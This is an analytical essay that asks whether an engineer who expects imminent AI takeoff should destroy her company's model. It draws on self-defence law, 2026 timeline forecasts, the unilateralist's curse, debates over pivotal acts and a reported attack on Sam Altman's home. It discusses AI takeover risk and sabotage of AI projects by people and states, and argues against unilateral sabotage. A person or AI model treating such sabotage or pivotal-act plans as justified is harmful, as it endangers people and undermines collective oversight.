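The traditional test comes from a dispute over the American ship *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed near Niagara Falls in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that a state must show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" (as quoted in Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law*, 2025). The engineer would fail this test because she has three months to deliberate and several means to choose from.

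Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, defends a looser standard in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this standard, a state may strike first if its enemy has committed itself to an attack and can carry it out, and if the state will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is some way off. Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) reports that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, rejected the view that imminence depends only on time and noted this "last feasible window of opportunity" standard.

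Schmitt applied it to Israel's attack on Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. He found that the case could be argued either way. Israel probably could not have reached an Iranian bomb once it was moved underground, but the planned talks suggested that the window was still open. If the window had a 50% chance of closing within a year, the chance of it closing in the two days before the meeting was about 0.4%. Schmitt also observed that Iran's guard was probably lower during the talks, so the window for a surprise attack may have been closing faster than the window for any attack.

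The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026. According to Duke University, the American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that Iran would become immune to attack "in about a year or a year and a half". If that estimate was right, waiting a few months would have carried little risk of losing the chance to attack. The better argument for haste in the Duke article is that earlier fighting had weakened Iran's air defences, which Iran was trying to rebuild with foreign help. If so, a later attack might still have been possible, but more people would have died. An American list of factors from 2016 allows for this by including whether there will be other opportunities to act with less harm to bystanders.

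Opinio Juris counts four states in favour of the last-window test and 120, the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, against any such widening of self-defence. Its larger objection is that the test has no clear limits. In 2022, when Schmitt rejected Russia's excuse for invading Ukraine, he required an enemy to have the capability to attack. In 2025 he was willing to count a capability the enemy was likely to acquire in the near term. The article objects that this could mean a week, a month or a year, and predicts that the test will lead to honest mistakes about other states' intentions and to many more dishonest excuses.

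A similar complaint predates these disputes. Crooked Timber's *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) argues that people who favour striking first "tend to overstate" how much would be lost by waiting and to underestimate the uncertainty of war. Its example is Iraq in March 2003, when the alternative to invasion was to let the weapons inspectors finish.

Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer, replies to such worries in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He thinks the *Caroline* test was always about necessity, with imminence only one part of it. A state must show that its enemy has threatened or committed an armed attack or something equivalent, that alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and that competent intelligence shows that it must act now. Oakley accepts that force may be necessary before an attack is imminent if "delay eliminates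 the option entirely", but he wants states to explain publicly what they knew and why nothing else would have worked. The engineer could at least write such an explanation before acting, though she might find it hard to explain why no alternative would work.

The legal debate also covers threats that depend on a chain of predictions. Rubio argued that Israel was about to attack Iran, that Iran would respond by attacking American bases, and that the United States therefore had to strike Iran first. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) objects that this doubles the uncertainty, since either country might have been persuaded to stop. It adds that the United States was helping to plan Israel's attack and should have withdrawn that help before using force. The engineer is in a similar position if she is helping to train the model she wants to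 destroy. She could stop working on it, and ask others to stop, before doing anything irreversible.

A last-window test is easiest to apply when everyone knows when the window will close. The last chance then comes just before that date, and anyone who acts months earlier has clearly acted too soon. When the date is uncertain, nobody can identify the last chance until it has passed, and a person can sincerely believe on any given day that it has arrived. The break-even formula avoids this problem by using the probability that the window will close during a particular delay. But it has the same weakness that Opinio Juris finds in the legal test, because the engineer supplies every number herself. If she wants to act tonight, she can justify it by raising her estimate of the act's value or lowering her estimate of the time left.

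## How far a belief in imminent takeoff can be trusted

The engineer's estimate of the closing risk depends on her belief that takeoff is about three months away. Outsiders can't check what she saw inside her company, but she can compare her belief with published forecasts. Forecasters have now made enough predictions with specific dates for her to see how far off they can be.

### Forecasts from late 2026

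On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a detailed forecast that draws on several methods. The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

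| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research that each extra point of AI capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
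| Run the Project's full model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |

The straight-line methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates may be too late. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the mid-2028 date too early. The full model includes the feedback from automation, but it gives later dates if its simulations must also match the much smaller speed-up the authors estimate for May 2026.

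Other forecasts vary widely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, and calls this the naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had anything close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

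The February date is about as near as the engineer's deadline, so her belief is not absurd. But it is the earliest date from any of the methods, and the overall forecast covers the whole of 2027. The February date is also for the arrival of an AI researcher, whereas she believes that people will be unable to correct AI by her deadline.

The length of takeoff matters as well as its date. Gan's scenario allows 18 months from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, which was the AI Futures Project's estimate for full speed. The November forecast leaves less time, because if coding had not been fully automated by then, AI could outperform top experts before 2028 only if that stage took less than 14 months. In its August update, the AI Futures Project had made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasting model, because a company must train a new AI model before it can benefit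 from most software improvements. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make takeoff last at least six months.

Two weeks of consultation would use up about 2.6% of an 18-month takeoff and about 8% of a six-month one. A day would use up 0.2% or 0.5%. These shares don't measure the risk that the window for influence closes during the wait, because people could lose their influence early in a takeoff or before it starts. The forecasts give a rough estimate of that risk if the window closes at a constant rate. If the window closed only when AI outperformed top experts, a 35% to 65% chance of that before 2028 would mean a risk of 1.4% to 3.5% over two weeks. If it closed as soon as a superhuman AI researcher arrived, with a median date of mid-February, the two-week risk would be about 10%. So even the earliest of these dates leaves time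 to call a colleague, and most leave time for a hearing.

### Signs of acceleration

The evidence that takeoff is imminent deserves to be taken seriously. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026). On a score METR used that combines many tests of AI models, Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

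*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

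In November, OpenAI published a second line of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. Like perplexity, this loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

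OpenAI had a reason not to publish these figures, since they show competitors where it stands. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). He also thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to it (according to Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Two leading companies have therefore reported unusually rapid progress in the same year, using different measures.

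### From faster research to loss of control

Both trends may have less alarming explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, a set of short posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The first model after the change of pace, from about March 2026, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and several larger training runs followed. If that is right, the steep fall is partly OpenAI catching up, and it should slow down once that is done. If AI is causing the fall, it should continue or get steeper. OpenAI's next few models could help show which explanation is right.

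The blogger nostalgebraist (in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024) has a similar doubt about Anthropic. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI research assistants, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor a year or so later. Perhaps Anthropic only benefited later from the same technique, in which case the speed-up would happen once and not compound. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

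METR saw evidence that these critics did not, which is a reason to trust it over them. But readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give a speed-up of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to 凤凰网, and the low end would be barely any acceleration.

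Falling loss is also an imperfect sign of what a model can do. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss, but Lorica notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not measure that stage. In OpenAI's figures, by contrast, loss has broken its trend while two broader indexes of capability have not. To explain this, METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

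Even if AI is speeding up AI research, superintelligence may not arrive soon. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think people were updating too quickly. He notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress usually accept that AI may automate this research, but think it will then lack data from fields where results are harder to collect. Evidence from inside an AI company isn't relevant to their argument. He also suspects that a good deal of Anthropic's speed-up comes from having more computing power for experiments.

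Even if AI keeps improving quickly, its effects could also be slowed because people and organizations may need years to change how they work. But this reassures the engineer less than it would a legislator, because what she fears could happen inside one company's computers before other institutions have changed.

There is good evidence that leading companies are making progress faster than before, and weaker evidence that AI is the main cause. There is very little evidence that people will lose the ability to correct AI within three months, which is the claim the engineer's argument depends on.

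### How earlier predictions turned out

In RAND's review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues found no body of resolved forecasts large enough to show whose probabilities to trust. Leading AI tests often become too easy within two years of release, and some models have already seen the questions in training. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to use, it was 2116. Even with the same definition, changing how the question was framed could move the answer by ten to fifteen years. RAND also reports that people with similar training who work in the same organization and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

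The engineer can learn more from forecasters who publish dated predictions and then grade them. The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The team never agreed that this pace was the most likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, that others on the team expected later dates, and that readers might treat the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Kokotajlo's median has since moved both earlier and later.

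| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

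The coding dates from April and earlier come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which also moved Eli Lifland's median from early 2032 to mid-2030. The milestones differ, but the changes are too large for that to explain them. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Less than three months later, he thought one would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Measured from November, his estimate of the time remaining had fallen by nearly half or more.

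For most of this period, the scenario looked too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario's prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026 had failed. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% depended mostly on measures such as test scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted.

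METR's report then seemed to reverse the verdict on that measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up in research from AI is about five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had badly underestimated it. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Part of the reversal may come from the difficulty of measuring the speed-up, since Lifland and colleagues had revised their earlier estimates of it more than once.

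AI progress has overtaken other cautious predictions too. In January, Ajeya Cotra made forecasts for 2026, and by early March her estimate of how long a software task AI could complete was clearly too low, as she recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026*. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Later in the year she decided that this prediction had failed too, but on a closer look she found the result more ambiguous.

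Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explained his mistakes, which makes them especially useful to the engineer. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he became less confident of full automation before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. AI then improved much more than he expected at large software tasks whose results are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimates that AI can handle such tasks when they are about 20 times as long as the ones it manages in METR's tests, where he had expected a factor of four. But on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, AI does worse than in METR's tests by a factor of two or three. An engineer who mostly sees a new model do work that is easy to check could therefore overestimate how close it is to replacing her.

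Experienced forecasters who publish their methods have recently misjudged the remaining time by a factor of about two, in some cases within a few months. The record therefore doesn't support acting on a three-month deadline as if it were a measurement. It also doesn't justify dismissing short forecasts because earlier ones failed.

The engineer can test her belief before acting on it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt credits Anthropic for making a prediction but wishes it had also predicted what would happen along the way. If takeoff is three months off, the engineer should be able to name something the model will do next week that it can't do today. She could write this down tonight and show it to a colleague. If the prediction failed, she would have a reason to move her deadline and would have lost only a week.

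### The most alarmed person moves first

Under the unilateralist's curse, the person who acts is the one with the most favourable estimate of the act. A deadline has a similar effect. By the break-even rule, someone stops consulting and acts once she thinks the risk of the window closing is too high to justify waiting. If several people agree about the value of the act but disagree about the time left, the one who thinks the window is closing fastest will act first, and she is also the most likely to have overestimated how fast it is closing.

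The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose each person estimates the rate at which the window is closing, and that the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose also that a typical error is a factor of two, which means that the logarithm of the error has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of log 2. The most alarmed person then overstates the rate by a typical factor of

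2ᵐ,

where m is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For five people m is 1.16, and for 100 it is 2.51. The last column of the table gives the chance that somebody will believe the median time to closure is three months or less when it is really a year.

| Number of people | Typical overstatement by the most alarmed | Chance that someone believes three months or less |
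|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.2 times | 11% |
| 20 | 3.6 times | 37% |
| 100 | 5.7 times | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 times | Over 99.9% |

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter on slowing development. In a group that large, somebody will almost certainly believe that takeoff is imminent, whether or not it is. Even if that person is sincere, well informed and careful, her belief gives the others little evidence about when takeoff will happen.

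If the engineer knew only that she was the most alarmed of five people, she should multiply her three-month median by about 2.2, which gives a little under seven months. The closing risk over two weeks would then fall from 10% to less than 5%. If she were the most alarmed of 100, her median should be about 17 months and her two-week risk about 2%. In the earlier example, where her reading of the act's value was 1, the break-even risk was 11%, so either correction would move her risk from just below break-even to well below it and strengthen the case for consulting. She can apply the correction without talking to anyone if she already has some idea of what the others believe. If she doesn't, the quickest way to find out is to ask them.

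The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but in late 2026 they were not. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence, Jurkovic had drawn on the same report, and Mowshowitz describes many people revising their forecasts because of it. By 19 November, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, had reported to readers well outside the field that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. If half of the variance in people's errors comes from a shared source, the most alarmed of five people overstates the rate by only about 1.8 times relative to the shared view, and the most alarmed of 100 by about 3.4 times. But everyone also has the shared error, which comparing estimates won't reveal, so agreement among forecasters who read the same report is much weaker evidence than it appears.

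The correction would also mislead someone who has much better evidence than other people. Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters should have changed their minds months before METR's report, based on what the companies were already saying. During 2026, the more alarmed forecasters were often more accurate about the pace of AI research, and even they underestimated it. If the whole group is too complacent, the most alarmed member may be the most accurate. If an engineer is the only person who has tested the newest model, she should discount her estimate less than the table suggests. But she should first check whether she knows something her colleagues don't, or has only drawn a stronger conclusion from the same results.

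### Acting as if takeoff were imminent

Some people accept that takeoff may not be near but think they should act as though it is. They reason that if it is far off, there will be plenty of time and many other people to deal with it, so their own choices matter only if it is close.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, examines this reasoning by comparing scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good someone can expect to do if a given date turns out to be right. Short timelines raise leverage in some ways, since fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI takeover is probably higher. But a later date gives people time to gather money and researchers and to understand the problem better.

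The note also points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027. A very fast transition makes it more likely that a few people will seize power, while a very slow one gives authoritarian countries more influence. On Forethought's estimate, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

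Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent takeover probably have the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away. Researchers and policymakers who can start at once should focus on the early end of that range, and donors should focus on the later end. Work on improving the future after a successful transition probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away. Forethought says it has limited confidence in these judgements. The engineer already works at a leading company and could start today, so the note gives her some reason to concentrate on short timelines.

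But the value of preparing for a takeoff date depends on the date's probability as well as on leverage, as Forethought says. Suppose someone would have the same leverage in 2027 and 2035, and she thinks takeoff is three times as likely in 2035. However vividly she imagines takeoff in 2027, she should expect to do three times as much good by preparing for 2035.

The reasoning is weaker still when it comes to destroying a model. A researcher who wrongly prepares for takeoff in 2027 has wasted some effort, though much of the work may be useful later. But if an engineer destroys her company's best model and is wrong about the date, she has done serious harm, so her choice matters even if takeoff is not close. Suppose the act is worth +1 if takeoff is three months away and −0.5 if it is not. If she gives the short date a 20% chance, the act is worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 on average, so she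 should not do it. She would have to think the short date more than one-third likely to expect the act to do more good than harm. If she acted as if the short date were certain, she would treat an expected loss of 0.2 as a gain of 1.

The original argument is partly right, because waiting loses the engineer her chance only if the window closes. If it stays open, she can consult people and still act. The break-even rule already accounts for this by multiplying the value of deciding later by 1 − h. Someone who also assumes that the window is about to close sets h to 1, which means no consultation could be worthwhile.

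Mowshowitz rejects plans that would take too long if the crucial events happen in 2027, and also plans that depend on them happening then and have no fallback. Destroying the model is a plan of the second kind. If takeoff is five years away, the engineer will have lost her access, her job and her colleagues' trust in the first three months, and won't have them when the danger arrives. Asking for a two-week shutdown and a hearing may provide some protection if takeoff is near, and she will probably still work at the company if it isn't.

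## Whether an act by one party could achieve its aim

The engineer could be right that she has three months left and still achieve nothing by destroying the model. Suppose an act has a chance p of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, and a chance r of bringing about one that would otherwise not happen, perhaps by provoking rivals to rush. If the catastrophe would do harm B and the act has other costs K, the act is worth

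(p − r)B − K.

The time left does not appear in this expression, so it matters only if it changes one of the quantities that do. However large B is, a tiny p can justify the act only if p is greater than r. Desperate people often miss this and reason that a large enough B justifies almost anything. If p is 1% and r is 2%, the act does harm, and a worse catastrophe makes the harm greater.

Someone who is certain of doom could still spoil other people's efforts to prevent it, so r isn't automatically zero for her. If governments have a 5% chance of preventing the catastrophe and her act lowers that to 4%, r is 1%. She can set r to zero only if she believes that nobody else has any chance at all.

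### The effects of planning a pivotal act

A pivotal act would end the danger of others building uncontrolled AI, so it is the clearest case of one party trying to solve the whole problem. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticized such plans in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022). He was concerned with plans in which a developer uses safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, which for him includes sabotage and threats as well as physical attack. He had heard dozens of people argue as follows:

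1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the two premises, though he would refer to what the world allows rather than what one group allows. He rejects the conclusion because the group need not do everything itself. It will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

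He also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone carries it out. A group that expects to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate that, and such people find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As the group grows, its members start to suspect newcomers who doubt the plan. Some people leave and tell other companies about it, and those companies then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder.

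Critch expects the group to lose its restraint too. Once the group had a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the group down or defend themselves. The group would have created part of this deadline itself, because its plan to attack gave competitors a reason to stop it.

Critch wants humanity to develop the means to disable the hardware running a runaway AI in an emergency, but he does not want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build it. In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he writes that a chief executive would be unnerved to employ people willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good. The executive would have to wonder whether they might "slip out with a thumb drive" and turn an AGI against their own employer.

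The engineer is close to being the employee this executive fears. If she destroyed the model, companies would have good reason to withdraw access from other people who share her worries. Those people would then be less able to notice and report dangers, so her act could make later warnings less likely even if it gained some time.

### Could governments do better?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments to act. His example was gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more contagious or deadlier. The world had seen frightening results and had plenty of ideas for regulation, but had not banned the research. Wentworth expected action on AI to be harder still, because AI's main dangers are less obvious than a plague and there is far more money in it.

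Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the problems of getting every major government to act. He thought aiming for a unilateral act made success many times more likely, even allowing for how others would react. Yudkowsky agreed with Wentworth about governments, calling Critch's emergency capability impossible in real life and challenging Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

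A simple comparison shows what they disagree about. Suppose that stopping every dangerous project would lower the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points. Let u be the chance that one group could do this alone, m the chance that governments could do it together, and c the extra risk, in percentage points, that the group creates by planning to act alone. Planning to act alone is better if

(u − m) × 50 > c.

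If u is 5% and m is a hundred times smaller, the left side is about 2.5 percentage points, so the plan could cause much fear and racing and still be the better choice. If m is 4% instead, the left side is only half a point, and a small increase in racing would outweigh it.

Wentworth may have set u too high. One commenter asked what the group would do after destroying the world's AI chips. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the factories. To succeed permanently, the group would need an AI that could defeat every army or in effect govern the world, and building one that did this safely might be barely easier than solving alignment completely. In a passage that Critch quotes with approval, Yudkowsky writes that an act strong enough to stop all other projects takes a lot of power, and that nothing with that much power is safe merely because it is weak. If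 people could carry out such an act today, they would not need to wait for AI. The engineer's credentials let her destroy one company's model, which is far less than a pivotal act.

Wentworth has also become slightly less pessimistic about governments. About a year after his original comment, he wrote that he should lose some credit for it because the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping AI work. He still did not expect a ban. Since then, employees of leading AI companies have called for government action in the open letter on pacing. This modestly supports Critch's argument, which depends on outsiders changing their minds as they see what AI can do.

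Critch's second post gives a fuller answer by separating a pivotal outcome, a change that puts humanity on a safer path, from the single act that people imagine would cause it. He argues that many institutions could produce the same outcome in stages, through what he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet together with devices that would disable any equipment apparently running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. Critch argues that a process is safer, because the world does not change all at once, and more practical, because nobody has to assemble a team willing to attack everyone else. He does not predict that humanity will manage one.

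Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had talked about burning all GPUs (the chips that train AI) to be open about how scary such an act would be. His reply seriously weakens Critch's example, which would need surveillance and force on a huge scale. It weakens the broader claim less, because countries would have less reason to fear surveillance they had agreed on beforehand than surveillance a company imposed on them.

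Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that finds itself able to commit one should do so. The commenter argued that well-meaning teams would not need to race, since each would be happy for another to go first. The commenter worried that a team might act before making sure its own AI was aligned, but asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased about this. The unilateralist's curse is one such reason, because if several teams could act, the one that most underestimates the danger of its own AI will tend to act first, even if all of them mean well.

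### Why stopping one company would not be enough

By April 2026, Yudkowsky was arguing that only governments could prevent extinction from AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's understanding. People who reject that prediction often say that anyone who believed it would have to approve of violence. Yudkowsky answers that unlawful violence would not prevent extinction, so it doesn't matter how strongly someone believes the prediction. In his analogy, however certain parents are that their child has cancer, they have no reason to kill puppies, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer".

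He argues that a ban on superintelligence can work only if it is effective everywhere. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already has more customers than it can supply, so if one company were ruined, others would buy the chips it would have bought. If one researcher never made the next discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. A country that banned data centres at home would still be in danger from those abroad.

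Yudkowsky contrasts this with causes where partial success helps. Blocking one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler. But if 5% of AI research stopped today, he expects everyone would still die, slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, because research done by many people in parallel does not slow in proportion when some of them leave.

He supports this with examples, not measurements, and the examples are more about the final outcome than the timing. Someone could accept that every company is replaceable and still hope to gain time, as the engineer does. One commenter on the post suspected that violent people also reason this way, and called it an "impoverished mental model".

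Her company would keep its chips, its staff and most of what it had learned, so it could train the model again, and its rivals would carry on in the meantime. She could therefore delay takeoff by at most the shorter of the company's rebuilding time and its lead over the nearest rival. If the company needs four months to rebuild and leads by two, the delay is at most two months. She would gain the year she hopes for only if both periods were at least a year. In Gan's scenario, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, which is just long enough, but her company would also have to take at least that long to rebuild.

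Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would gain only two or three days. Larsen and Dean expect their compute cap to gain about a year, but the cap would apply to the whole industry.

Individual researchers are also becoming easier to replace as AI does more of the work. If that trend continues, losing any one person will slow research even less.

The premise is weakest when the party is a country. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so if it stopped, only about a tenth of the two countries' combined compute would remain in use. Development would probably slow a great deal at first. But chip makers could then sell to buyers elsewhere, so a national ban would cause a shorter delay unless it also controlled exports. Yudkowsky recalls raising a similar problem with supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres, who later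 added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without comparable regulations. One large country could therefore delay superintelligence by a valuable amount of time, though a delay would not amount to permanent prevention.

People whom a company could replace in a week can still matter by influencing others, as Coxon did with his public warning. Replaceability is a strong objection to removing one participant, since its competitors have no reason to stop, but a much weaker objection to persuasion, which can change what the competitors do. The engineer therefore has more to gain from convincing people at two companies than from destroying the work of one.

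### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas the same day. Prosecutors allege that he had come to kill Altman and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). He also faces state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the attempted murder and arson charges (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). If convicted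 in state court, he could receive 19 years to life in prison.

The federal complaint describes a document that officers say he was carrying. In a passage quoted by Newsday (2026), the document discussed the risk of AI to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors say it also called for the killing of AI executives. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that he was receiving treatment and that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The allegations about his motives are unproven, and if his lawyer is right, the case is little evidence of what a belief in imminent takeoff leads people to do.

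The attack injured nobody, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and there is no sign that it slowed OpenAI. The steep fall in pretraining loss that the company reported in November continued after April.

The attack did cause trouble for people who campaign against the risks of AI. Some commentators called the suspect an activist for PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (PauseAI, 2026), the group condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years but had never held a role or attended an event. It accused a few commentators of using the attack to make the whole AI safety movement look extremist. Yudkowsky also believes that violence has harmed his cause, and notes that some opponents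 of regulation had openly taunted its supporters to turn violent.

He adds that, statistically, nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful ones work and 80% confident that violent ones do not, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Another commenter distrusted such studies, because successful violent movements may hide or excuse what they did and researchers may be reluctant to publish findings that favour violence. These doubts make the general record less certain than Yudkowsky suggests, but they do not affect his point that the other companies would continue.

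### Threats of sabotage between states

States can do much more than individuals. A government can close companies on its own territory, and a powerful one can threaten projects abroad. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a decisive lead in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the threat is credible, no state makes the attempt and no sabotage is needed.

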